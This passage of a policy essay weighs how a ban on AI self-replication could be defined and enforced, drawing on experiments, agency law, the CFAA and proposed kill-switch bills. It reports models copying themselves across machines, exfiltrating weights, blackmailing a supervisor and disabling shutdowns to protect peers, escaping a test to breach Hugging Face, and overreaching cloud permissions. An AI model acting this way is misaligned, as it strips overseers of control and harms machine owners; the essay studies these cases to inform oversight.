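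They also ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, so the researchers themselves divided it among the boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take more than 20 minutes. Real outbreaks have involved far more devices. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou and Freeman calculated that a past network of two million hijacked devices could hold about 133,000 copies of such a model. Together, the copies would have the computing power of roughly 40 high-end GPUs, so here too the number of copies is a poor measure of what the system can do.

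Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the study's conclusion. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports his objections that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and he argued that it still failed to support the headline. The Dispute Index lists the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo among those who raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

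Kurtzer's most damaging point is the separate server, because it means the experiment doesn't show self-replication in the sense of the title, where an AI system spreads without a data centre. The open machines are also a serious limitation, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this, calling the result an upper bound on success in the real world. The instruction to spread matters a great deal for the escaped copy but hardly at all for the deliberate release, where a person gives that instruction.

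Zhou and Freeman mostly avoid claiming to have shown full self-replication. They write that small models "may be months away", and Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when putting them together. The researchers roughly estimate that, if small models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2 on the same simplified test by the end of 2026. Small models got better at installation when they could read notes left by earlier copies, with success rising from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones.

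Saxton's own trial shows how limited the models that run on the cheapest hardware still are. He put a model with 1 billion weights on the small computer that runs his lights and gave it a list of three devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light, which wasn't on the list and doesn't exist.

### Machines without real defences

None of these experiments tested an agent against a network that someone was defending. Air and colleagues gave each target a single, easy weakness and left out the firewalls and intrusion detection that a company would normally have. Guan and colleagues made sure every machine in their network had at least one weakness, and they installed no antivirus software. The Fudan agents didn't have to break into any machines.

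So the success rates don't show how far such a system would spread on the internet, and they are probably much higher than they would be on a well-run network. They may be too low in other respects, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, and Air and colleagues didn't train any model for the task or tune the harness to it.

New copies could also be running before anyone notices the intrusion. In Air and colleagues' tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median organization takes 10 days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 security report that they cite. Moving a 119-gigabyte file and starting a model on a GPU may not stand out, because many companies do this every day for legitimate reasons. The autoscaler poses the same difficulty for a legal definition.

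### Copying that nobody asked for

In all the experiments so far, researchers told the agent to replicate or gave it tasks that were explicitly about copying. They measured ability, which Air and colleagues distinguish from propensity, meaning whether a system tries to replicate. A system would need both to escape on its own, but it needs only the ability when a person deliberately releases it, because that person supplies the motive.

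In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang and colleagues studied agents' tendency to replicate. They put agents in charge of a realistic cluster, a group of machines under common management software, and gave them ordinary goals such as balancing the load or keeping a service running. They recorded whether the agent decided to replicate, whether it created a working replica and whether this solved the original problem. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate when the service came under pressure.

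An agent that copies itself while balancing load may only be doing what an autoscaler would. The finding becomes worrying if the agent makes more copies than the task needs or puts them outside the cluster. Zhang and colleagues include "escaped instances" among the possible outcomes, but their basic milestones don't require extra copies or copies outside the cluster.

Other researchers have prompted escape attempts by giving a model a reason to escape. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to get its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Meinke and colleagues found that some models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts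 in its own evaluations. So models will sometimes try to copy themselves without being told to, but the known examples come from situations researchers designed to prompt it.

Waiting for a spontaneous case before acting would be risky. When UK AISI introduced RepliBench, it argued for early detection of the ability to self-replicate because the harm could be especially hard to reverse. It said the consequences could range from something like a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

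### How the definition changes the verdict

The table applies four possible definitions of self-replication to the main experiments. The first requires a copy that has the original's weights and runs without the original's help. The second covers any working copy, including a surrogate or an agent whose model runs elsewhere. The third requires a copy that then copies itself, and the fourth requires a copy that nobody told the agent to make.

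| Experiment | Same weights, running alone | Any working copy | Copies again | Nobody asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Black and colleagues, RepliBench | Separate steps only | Separate steps only | Not tested | No |
| *Dive into the Agent Matrix* | Not a criterion | Yes | Not a criterion | Yes |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
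| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT agents | No | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Guan and colleagues | Only in the separate test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhou and Freeman | No | Yes | Only with a model on another server | No |

Under the first definition, a legislator could accurately say that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had never replicated, but that would not be very reassuring. The second definition covers both models, but it also covers an agent that adds a server at a busy time, and the rented-server case among the nine. Requiring a copy that copies itself again would bring a ban closer to what people fear about worms, but it would allow an agent to make a hundred working copies of itself as long as none of them made another.

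The fourth definition gives the strangest result. It excludes the chain across three continents because a person typed the instruction that started it, but it includes the agents that were only trying to balance a load.

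## Is it enough to ban copying that no human has authorized?

In Air and colleagues' test, the researchers told an agent to spread, and it copied itself across four countries onto machines they had rented. A ban on copying without human authorization, like the example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, would not cover this because the agent had permission at every step. If the same agent received the same instruction on the open internet, it would be taking over strangers' machines, and the ban would cover that only if it also required the strangers' permission.

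Under the authorization test, self-replication is illegal when nobody entitled to permit the copy has permitted it. The test suits ordinary services because operators want the copies their autoscalers make. Regulators also don't have to measure what a model could do in theory. But the test works only if the law specifies who can give permission, what the permission covers and what form it takes.

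### Who may give permission, and for what

Several people could claim the right to approve a copy. The developer controls the weights of a closed model, while the publisher of an open-weight model has usually given everyone permission in advance through a licence. The operator decides what an agent may do, and the user gives it tasks within those limits. The owner of a machine decides what may run on it.

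A sensible ban would require at least two permissions for each copy, one from the operator and one from whoever controls the machine where the copy will run. An operator that runs copies in its own data centre can give both. If the weights are secret, the developer would also have to agree. A stranger who offers an escaping model a free server has permitted the use of the server but has no right to permit the use of the weights.

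A human can authorize one copy, a set number of copies, or copying for a particular purpose or period. Purpose is a weak limit by itself, since an agent can describe almost any copy as helping with its task. Software can easily check how many copies exist, whether they run on approved machines and whether the permission has expired. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act in people's online accounts, recommends permission that is explicit, specific to a task and revocable. The user should know how long the permission lasts and which actions need separate confirmation.

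The form of authorization matters because the law often accepts informal permission. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out US rules on agents in the older sense, people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An agent has whatever authority they reasonably understand the principal to have given them, and it needs to be in writing only if another law requires that. An inspector who finds 300 running sessions can't check a conversation that nobody recorded, so a replication ban should probably require a dated record that names the person who gave permission and states its limits.

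### Approving each copy or setting limits in advance

Automatic scaling is too fast for a rule that a person must approve each copy. If someone spent 30 seconds on each of the autoscaler's 200 serving copies, approving them all would take 100 minutes.

Subagents raise the same difficulty because people use agents so they can leave them to work unattended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at first asked for approval before every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. under looser settings, and it worked until 5 a.m. An agent like this would spend most of the night waiting if it needed approval for each subagent.

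The workable alternative is standing permission, where a person with time to think sets limits once, in advance, and software makes copies within them without asking again. The grammar service's cap of eight machines is an example.

However, standing permission can go out of date. An operator who allowed 20 subagents when the model could barely edit a file might not want 20 subagents running its much more capable successor. It would make sense for the permission to lapse when the operator changes the model, as well as on a fixed date.

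### When one agent instructs another

A copy often receives its permissions through several intermediaries. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe how permission passes from the human user to the operator, then to a lead agent, its subagents and the tools they use. They argue that people should be able to trace every important action to a human, confirm that it stayed within the authority that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, they found that few documented systems reliably allow all three.

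Under agency law, a human agent may appoint a subagent only if they have the authority to do so. If the same rule applied to AI agents, one with permission to launch 20 subagents couldn't let each of them launch 20 more, for a total of 420, unless the operator had allowed that too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the law also makes the human agent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An AI agent can't bear that responsibility, so it has to fall on the operator.

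Engineers have ways to stop permission from growing as it passes down the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation that covers only some of the delegator's powers, applies only under certain conditions or ends after a fixed number of handovers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers systems that use cryptographic tokens, a kind of digital pass, for the same purpose. An agent can add restrictions to its pass before handing it on but can't remove any. In some of these systems, though, a model determines how much permission the task needs, so the pass may be too broad from the start.

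*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests separate rules on which permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent may be good at its own task without being able to judge whether another agent is trustworthy.

Withdrawing permission is complicated when agents share a helper agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one design in which an operator can revoke a single link in a chain of permissions, but a shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid chain leads to it. This is reasonable for a translation agent with two customers. Under a replication ban, the same rule would let a copy lawfully keep running after one operator withdrew permission, as long as another chain remained valid.

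It is also easy to lose track of where an instruction came from. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a subagent receives the lead agent's instruction where a user's message would normally go, so every task looks fully authorized within the subagent's conversation. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is handed over, while it is still recognizable as the lead agent's choice.

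### "Finish this however you can"

Many users give an AI agent a goal and leave the method open. In agency law, such an instruction carries some implied authority. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, explains that an agent may do whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as a reasonable person would understand them. A driver hired to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. An agent hired to buy gaming books may sign a purchase contract, but not one that gives up the buyer's right to a trial over an unrelated matter.

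By this standard, "finish this however you can" would probably authorize subagents in a product that normally uses them, but almost certainly not a copy on a stranger's machine. In cases between these two, a court would have to decide what a reasonable agent would have understood the instruction to allow, and nobody has much experience applying that test to software.

Anthropic uses a stricter rule in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model, instead of the user, reviews risky actions. Whatever the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete a set of branches from a shared server.

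Even with this rule, the reviewing model has trouble judging whether a user has consented. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the model let 17% through. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A law can avoid much of this guesswork by stating that a general instruction never authorizes copying to machines the operator has not named.

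### How courts have read "without authorization"

American courts have long interpreted similar words in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. Van Buren had a valid password, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

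The majority treated authorization as a yes-or-no question. Someone who may open a folder doesn't violate the CFAA by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but someone who gets into a folder that is closed to them does. If a replication ban borrowed the CFAA's phrase, courts might read it the same way. An agent with a working password to a cloud account could install a copy there against its operator's written policy, and a judge might still find that the agent was authorized to access the account. In a footnote, the majority left open whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies do too.

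The court was interpreting one statute's definition, so a legislature could choose a broader one. But the majority warned that if every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, employees who read the news at work would be criminals. A replication ban that covered every breach of an operator's policy could likewise apply to a user who opened one more session than the policy allowed.

It is just as uncertain whose permission counts. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users, and in March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge found an agent's access may be illegal once a website has forbidden it, even if the user agreed to it. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the resulting restrictions because it considered the user, not Perplexity,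 to have accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen points out that the judges therefore never decided whether the access was authorized. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

This reasoning works for an assistant that shops when a user asks it to, but it is less helpful for an escaped copy. The digital-rights group EFF quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". If nobody asked a model to copy itself, a court may not find a person responsible. The judges left room for a different outcome with more autonomous agents, but a ban should name the responsible person in advance, most naturally the operator.

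### When approval becomes a habit

Some critics would expect human authorization to become a formality, and there is good evidence for this. In an early Anthropic count, Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97% and reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users let the agent act without any confirmation in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

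Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

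Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the rejected plans surely had nothing to do with safety, but the higher rate suggests that users read the plans. Approving a plan that includes "up to 20 subagents" is a form of standing permission. The evidence on habit is therefore mostly an argument against requiring approval for each copy, even though that rule looks stricter.

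Software can then enforce the limits that a person has set. In auto mode, the second model reviews the launch of a subagent, among other actions. This review can prevent mistakes, but the model's decision would hardly count as human authorization if no person had set limits for it to apply.

### Permission for something nobody can stop

People can also authorize copying that they later can't stop. In agency law, a principal may withdraw an agent's authority at any time, but the withdrawal takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. A copy that runs on an unknown machine and doesn't check for messages might never get this notice. *Delegation Rights* warns that delegation without effective revocation starts to resemble a transfer of the account, and with a self-copying agent, the person would be transferring the use of an AI system to no particular recipient.

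A legislature could deal with this by treating permission as valid only while the person who gave it, or a named successor, can withdraw it and stop the copies. This would be a substantial addition to the authorization test, because a signed and dated permission would no longer be enough and the operator would also have to show that the shutdown works.

A self-copying agent can keep acting on a person's original permission long after that person has changed their mind. People may lawfully do many other things they can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights, but a downloaded file stays where it is until a person runs it.

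### Permission under false pretences

An agent could also get permission by asking to "start a helper process" without saying that the helper is a full copy of itself on an outside server. Under the American Law Institute's rules on loyalty, a principal's consent excuses an agent's breach of duty only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A replication ban could borrow both conditions. The operator's record would then have to include what the person saw before agreeing, such as the number of copies and where they would run.

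Sometimes an outsider deceives the agent through an attack called prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent follows as if they came from its user. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorization. A user who asked an agent to summarize a page has not permitted it to copy itself just because the page contained instructions to do so.

Other permissions are sincere but come from someone with no right to give them, such as an employee who lets an agent copy itself onto a customer's server. The March ruling against Perplexity followed an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. As the legal news site Mondaq summarizes the principle, a platform's operator can revoke outside access even if its users have agreed to it. Requiring two permissions would have the same effect here, since the employee can't consent for the customer. An AI operator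 who reasonably relied on a false permission might deserve a lighter penalty, but would still have to remove the copy.

### What human assistance would add

IDAIS calls for human "assistance" as well as approval. Requiring both has an advantage over requiring approval alone, because an inattentive person can easily click "yes" but is less likely to carry out several steps by accident. If a person had to enter a key for each new machine, a chain like Air and colleagues' would stop at the first machine where nobody did.

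It is hard to decide when the assistance has to happen. Requiring it for every copy would rule out automatic copying. If help in advance is enough, Guan and colleagues' worm would meet the requirement, because the researchers wrote its installation tools. The requirement also does little to stop someone who wants the copies and is willing to keep helping.

A ban on copying that no human has authorized would be more useful as a rule for copies that leave the operator's named machines. These are much rarer than ordinary serving copies and sessions, so a person could authorize each one by opening the new account or releasing the weights with a key that the agent can't use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* takes a similar approach to sensitive systems, granting access only for the duration of the immediate task and, where appropriate, requiring approval by a person or a third party.

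### The nine cases

The table compares two versions of the test. In the loose version, any person's permission counts, however general. The strict version requires recorded permission, from both the operator and whoever controls the machine, that specifies a number of copies, a list of places and an end date.

| Case | Who has agreed to what | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | The operator set the rules and controls the machines | Allowed | Allowed |
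| Backup | The operator scheduled it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Subagent team | The operator set up the agent to launch subagents | Allowed | Allowed up to the stated number |
| Download | The user chose to run the model at home | Allowed | Allowed, since a person made the copy |
| Rented server | The operator approved a budget | Unclear | Banned until the operator approves the server |
| Forgotten agent | The owner approved it once | Allowed | Banned after the end date |
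| Trained successor | The operator may or may not have approved its deployment | Unclear | Banned unless the operator approved it |
| Deliberate release | A person wants every copy | Allowed | Banned on hijacked machines, possibly allowed on rented ones |
| Escaped copy | Nobody has agreed | Banned | Banned |

Whether the agent was authorized to rent the server depends on how its budget is interpreted. Under agency law, the rental might be incidental to the task, much as buying petrol was for the driver. By analogy with *Van Buren*, the rental was authorized because the agent had a working means of payment. Under Anthropic's rule, however, it was not authorized, because the agent chose the server by itself.

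Anthropic's rule seems the best of the three for a replication ban because its drawback is easy to avoid. An agent without permission to rent servers would have to ask, which might delay the operator by a few hours, but one more line in the budget could allow two servers from a particular company until the task ends. Agents sometimes take more than a task requires. In one incident at Anthropic, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account before auto mode stopped it.

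The deliberate release is the hardest case for this test. The loose version allows it because a person wanted every copy. The strict version bans copies on machines that the agent breaks into, which anti-hacking law may already cover. But the strict version might still allow the release if the agent earned money and rented servers honestly, with each cloud company's agreement, and the person who released it set a written limit of ten million copies and an end date 50 years away.

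Only the condition that permission must be revocable would clearly cover this version of the case. A prosecutor could then ignore the paperwork and prove that the person who released the agent cannot stop the copies.

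## Can someone find and shut down every running copy?

Under the control test, copying is legal as long as an identified party can list every copy and stop them all within a stated time. A company with 200,000 open sessions passes if it can end them in, say, ten minutes. Someone who has a single copy running on a server they can't find fails, even if they have signed permission for it. The test therefore covers the case authorization handles worst, in which a person sincerely wanted the copies but can't stop them.

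The words "identified party" and "every copy" cause most of the difficulty. If the party is the model's developer, it has to be able to stop copies on strangers' computers, whereas an operator only has to stop the copies its own systems have started.

### What two American bills would require

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. A full shutdown meant ending the training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them.

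An escaped copy is by definition outside the developer's control, so a developer could have carried out a full shutdown under SB 1047 while the copy kept running. The bill dealt with escapes mainly through reporting. If an escape of the weights demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell California's attorney general.

The definition of a derivative broadly included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, but it had an odd gap for copies fine-tuned with a modest amount of computing power. These counted as fine-tuned derivatives only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition would cover a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 only if a court treated it as combined with other software.

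Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting. The message doesn't mention the shutdown duty. But his objection about size applies to any replication ban that uses the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations, because the model with 27 billion weights that copied itself across four countries almost certainly took far fewer to train.

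The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, puts the duty on companies that run AI services. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It applies to a company if the system took over $100 million worth of computing power to develop, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

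Within 90 days of the bill's becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts
- shut the system down

Companies would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident". These incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include loss of control, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, which is the closest the bill comes to covering self-replication.

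After an incident, the department could order the company to take any of the four actions, in proportion to the danger. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or require a list of copies. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to two recent events, including a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had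 not released, so the exclusion might apply. A lawyer could argue that it doesn't, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. It would be safer to amend the text so that an escape from a test counts.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January.

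Some of the unease about the idea comes from abroad. POLITICO reported in July that other governments were increasingly wary of Washington's apparent control over American models used worldwide, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". A replication ban could avoid this dispute, because the control test requires only that the operator can stop the copies. Whether a government may order the operator to stop them is a separate decision.

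### What an operator would need

To shut down every running copy, an operator first needs a list of them. For ordinary services this list is much shorter than the list of sessions, because one serving copy can handle many sessions, and ending the copy ends them all. DeepSeek could have stopped its estimated 200,000 conversations by ending a few dozen serving copies. The list also has to include the software that starts copies, since an autoscaler or recovery program may replace copies the operator has just stopped. Copies that agents start on other companies' services are harder to track, because the operator's scheduling software has no record of them.

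The Hugging Face break-in shows that an operator may know little about what its agents are doing elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, five days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. An operator that takes that long to trace a conspicuous attack to its own agents will probably take longer to find a copy that runs without attracting attention.

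The operator also needs physical control of the machines, or help from someone who has it. In its own data centre, it can cut the power. On rented machines, it can usually end its own programs, but if an agent has changed the passwords or opened an account in another name, only the cloud company can stop the copy. The operator would then need a contact at the cloud company who answers at night and a contract that lets the company act on the request.

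SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to record customers' identities, means of payment and internet addresses, and to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. But these duties would have applied only to clusters with tens of thousands of modern GPUs, and only when a customer used enough computing power to train a model above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A server with eight GPUs, each doing about 10^15 operations a second, would take around 400 years to reach that threshold, yet it could run a capable agent today. A replication ban would need a much lower threshold for cloud companies, perhaps any rental of a machine that can run a large model, and the extra record-keeping would be a real burden on small hosts. Even then, the ban's cloud rules would miss copies on household devices like those in Anthropic's small-device study,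 because no cloud company hosts them.

Modified copies are hard to recognize. Software can identify an exact copy of a weights file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but changing one weight changes the hash. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, changes nearly all of them. An investigator with access to the file could compare its weights with the original's, and one without access could compare the two models' answers to the same questions. Neither comparison would reveal a surrogate copy built on an unrelated model. It seems better to record each launch when it happens, including which agent started it and where the copy runs, so that the operator doesn't have to recognize copies by their resemblance to the original. But this works only for launches through software the operator controls, so the record would not include an escaped copy.

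Finally, operators need drills. A company may believe it can stop every copy in ten minutes, then discover in an emergency that its monitoring software restarts half of them, or that the only person with the right password is away. Neither bill requires drills, although Homeland Security could add them to its rules. A company with millions of users can't switch off its whole service every month for practice, but it could shut down one region at a time, or plant a few harmless test copies outside its usual systems and time how long its staff take to find them.

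The bills are vague about the time limit too. SB 1047 says "promptly", while the AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to confirm "as soon as practicable" that they have obeyed an order. A drill would give legislators a number to write into the law. The reporting deadlines are far too long to use for this. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, which allows 360 to 720 generations in 15 days.

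Shutting down every copy can do harm if hospitals or power companies rely on the model. Both bills would therefore require weighing the risk to critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act also suggests milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential work to an earlier version. Under a replication ban, an operator might block all new launches before ending the copies already running, which would contain the problem while customers switch to something else.

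### Stopping, revoking access and deleting

"Shut down" can mean several things. The operator can stop the service by ending the programs that run the model, which also ends every session. It can revoke customers' access, but the model may keep running for the company's own staff or agents. It can also delete the weights, which are the files anyone would need to start the model again.

Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 late on Friday 12 June 2026, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The US government had ordered it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company cut off every customer to make sure it complied. The episode is good evidence that a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model from the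 public. It's much weaker evidence that anyone could shut down self-replicated copies, because customers were using a service on machines that Anthropic managed. A surrogate copy that an agent had already put on a rented server wouldn't have needed access to Anthropic's models.

The AI Kill Switch Act would go further than revoking access, but it wouldn't require deletion. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights and the system's records. Investigators would need both to work out what went wrong. Some developers want to keep their weights for other reasons. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says the company will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer offers.

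*On model weight preservation*, a forum discussion of that commitment, includes an argument that keeping the weights after an emergency could be reckless, since an outsider might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. It also describes a possible compromise of storing the weights offline and in isolation, as laboratories store smallpox.

The control test can work without requiring deletion, because a stored file isn't running. If the test did require deletion, every operator with locked backups would fail. Keeping an isolated copy that takes two people to unlock would preserve the evidence and make a restart unlikely. Deletion makes more sense for files that an agent has left on outside machines, where nobody can guard them.

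### Models that interfere with shutdown

The means to stop a system are less useful if the system interferes with them. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found that leading models sometimes do this in tests. In the best-known example, Anthropic's test of a Claude model, the model threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study by computer scientists in California, tested whether models would also protect each other. The researchers gave a model an ordinary task, such as grading a second model or managing the server that held its files. Doing the task faithfully would get the second model shut down. Nobody told the first model to prevent the shutdown, but all eight models tested did so at least some of the time, at rates of up to 99%. They raised the other model's grades, disabled the shutdown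 process or copied the other model's weights elsewhere.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another model, compared with 1% when it didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing the tasks and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

It isn't clear how much of this would happen outside a test. Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that earlier results on self-preservation came largely from prompts stressing how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that language, which companies almost never use, the behaviour nearly disappeared. But Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that her team's prompts had no such language. Her team doesn't know why the models behaved as they did, but considers role-playing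 one possible explanation.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that this is much evidence about catastrophes, because the tests he examines involved no serious harm, and a model that values human welfare might behave differently if its actions threatened that welfare. He also cites evidence that resistance disappears when people tell a model clearly how and why it should shut down. Thorstad is right that these experiments can't show what a model would do in a catastrophe, but a replication ban also has to deal with less dramatic failures, such as an agent that moves some files because it has misunderstood its task.

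An operator can prepare for interference without settling the dispute. A shutdown shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation, so the controls and the inventory should be on systems that no agent can change. In the peer-preservation tests, models could interfere because the task gave them access to the relevant files, scores or settings. Some companies now let agents manage servers and supervise other agents, which gives those agents much the same access. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* demands an off-switch for powerful AI systems, but an operator can't rely on an off-switch if an agent has the password to it.

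### How uncontrolled copies accumulate

Even a careful operator may lose control of a copy occasionally. Let U be the number of copies outside control, and A the number of authorized copies. Each uncontrolled copy leaves m successors per generation on average, counting itself if it is still running. Each authorized copy has a chance e of giving rise to an uncontrolled one. The number of uncontrolled copies in the next generation is then

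next U = mU + eA

Suppose each uncontrolled copy makes one more, and people then find and remove 60% of the total. This gives m = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so any group of escaped copies dies out if nothing adds to it. But if A is 1,000 and e is 0.001, the authorized copies add one escape per generation, and U levels off at 5, where U = 0.8U + 1. The table compares this constant authorized population with one that grows by 10% per generation. In both cases, U starts at zero and the values shown for it are averages.

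| Generation | A, fixed | U, if A is fixed | A, growing 10% | U, if A is growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 2,594 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4.9 | 6,727 | 22 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 17,449 | 58 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 117,391 | 391 |

In time, the number of uncontrolled copies also grows by 10% per generation, even though people remove them just as successfully as before. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that the number of uncontrolled copies can grow without limit even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average, if a growing authorized population keeps producing new ones.

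A regulator who looked only at percentages could miss that the number of uncontrolled copies keeps rising when the population grows. The ratio settles at one uncontrolled copy for every 300 authorized ones, compared with one for every 200 in a fixed population, so the operator's record would look better.

The result is also very sensitive to m. With a fixed authorized population, if people remove 55% of the uncontrolled copies instead of 60%, m is 0.9 and U settles at 10. If they remove half, m is 1 and U rises by one every generation. If they remove less than half, the uncontrolled copies grow exponentially even if no more escape.

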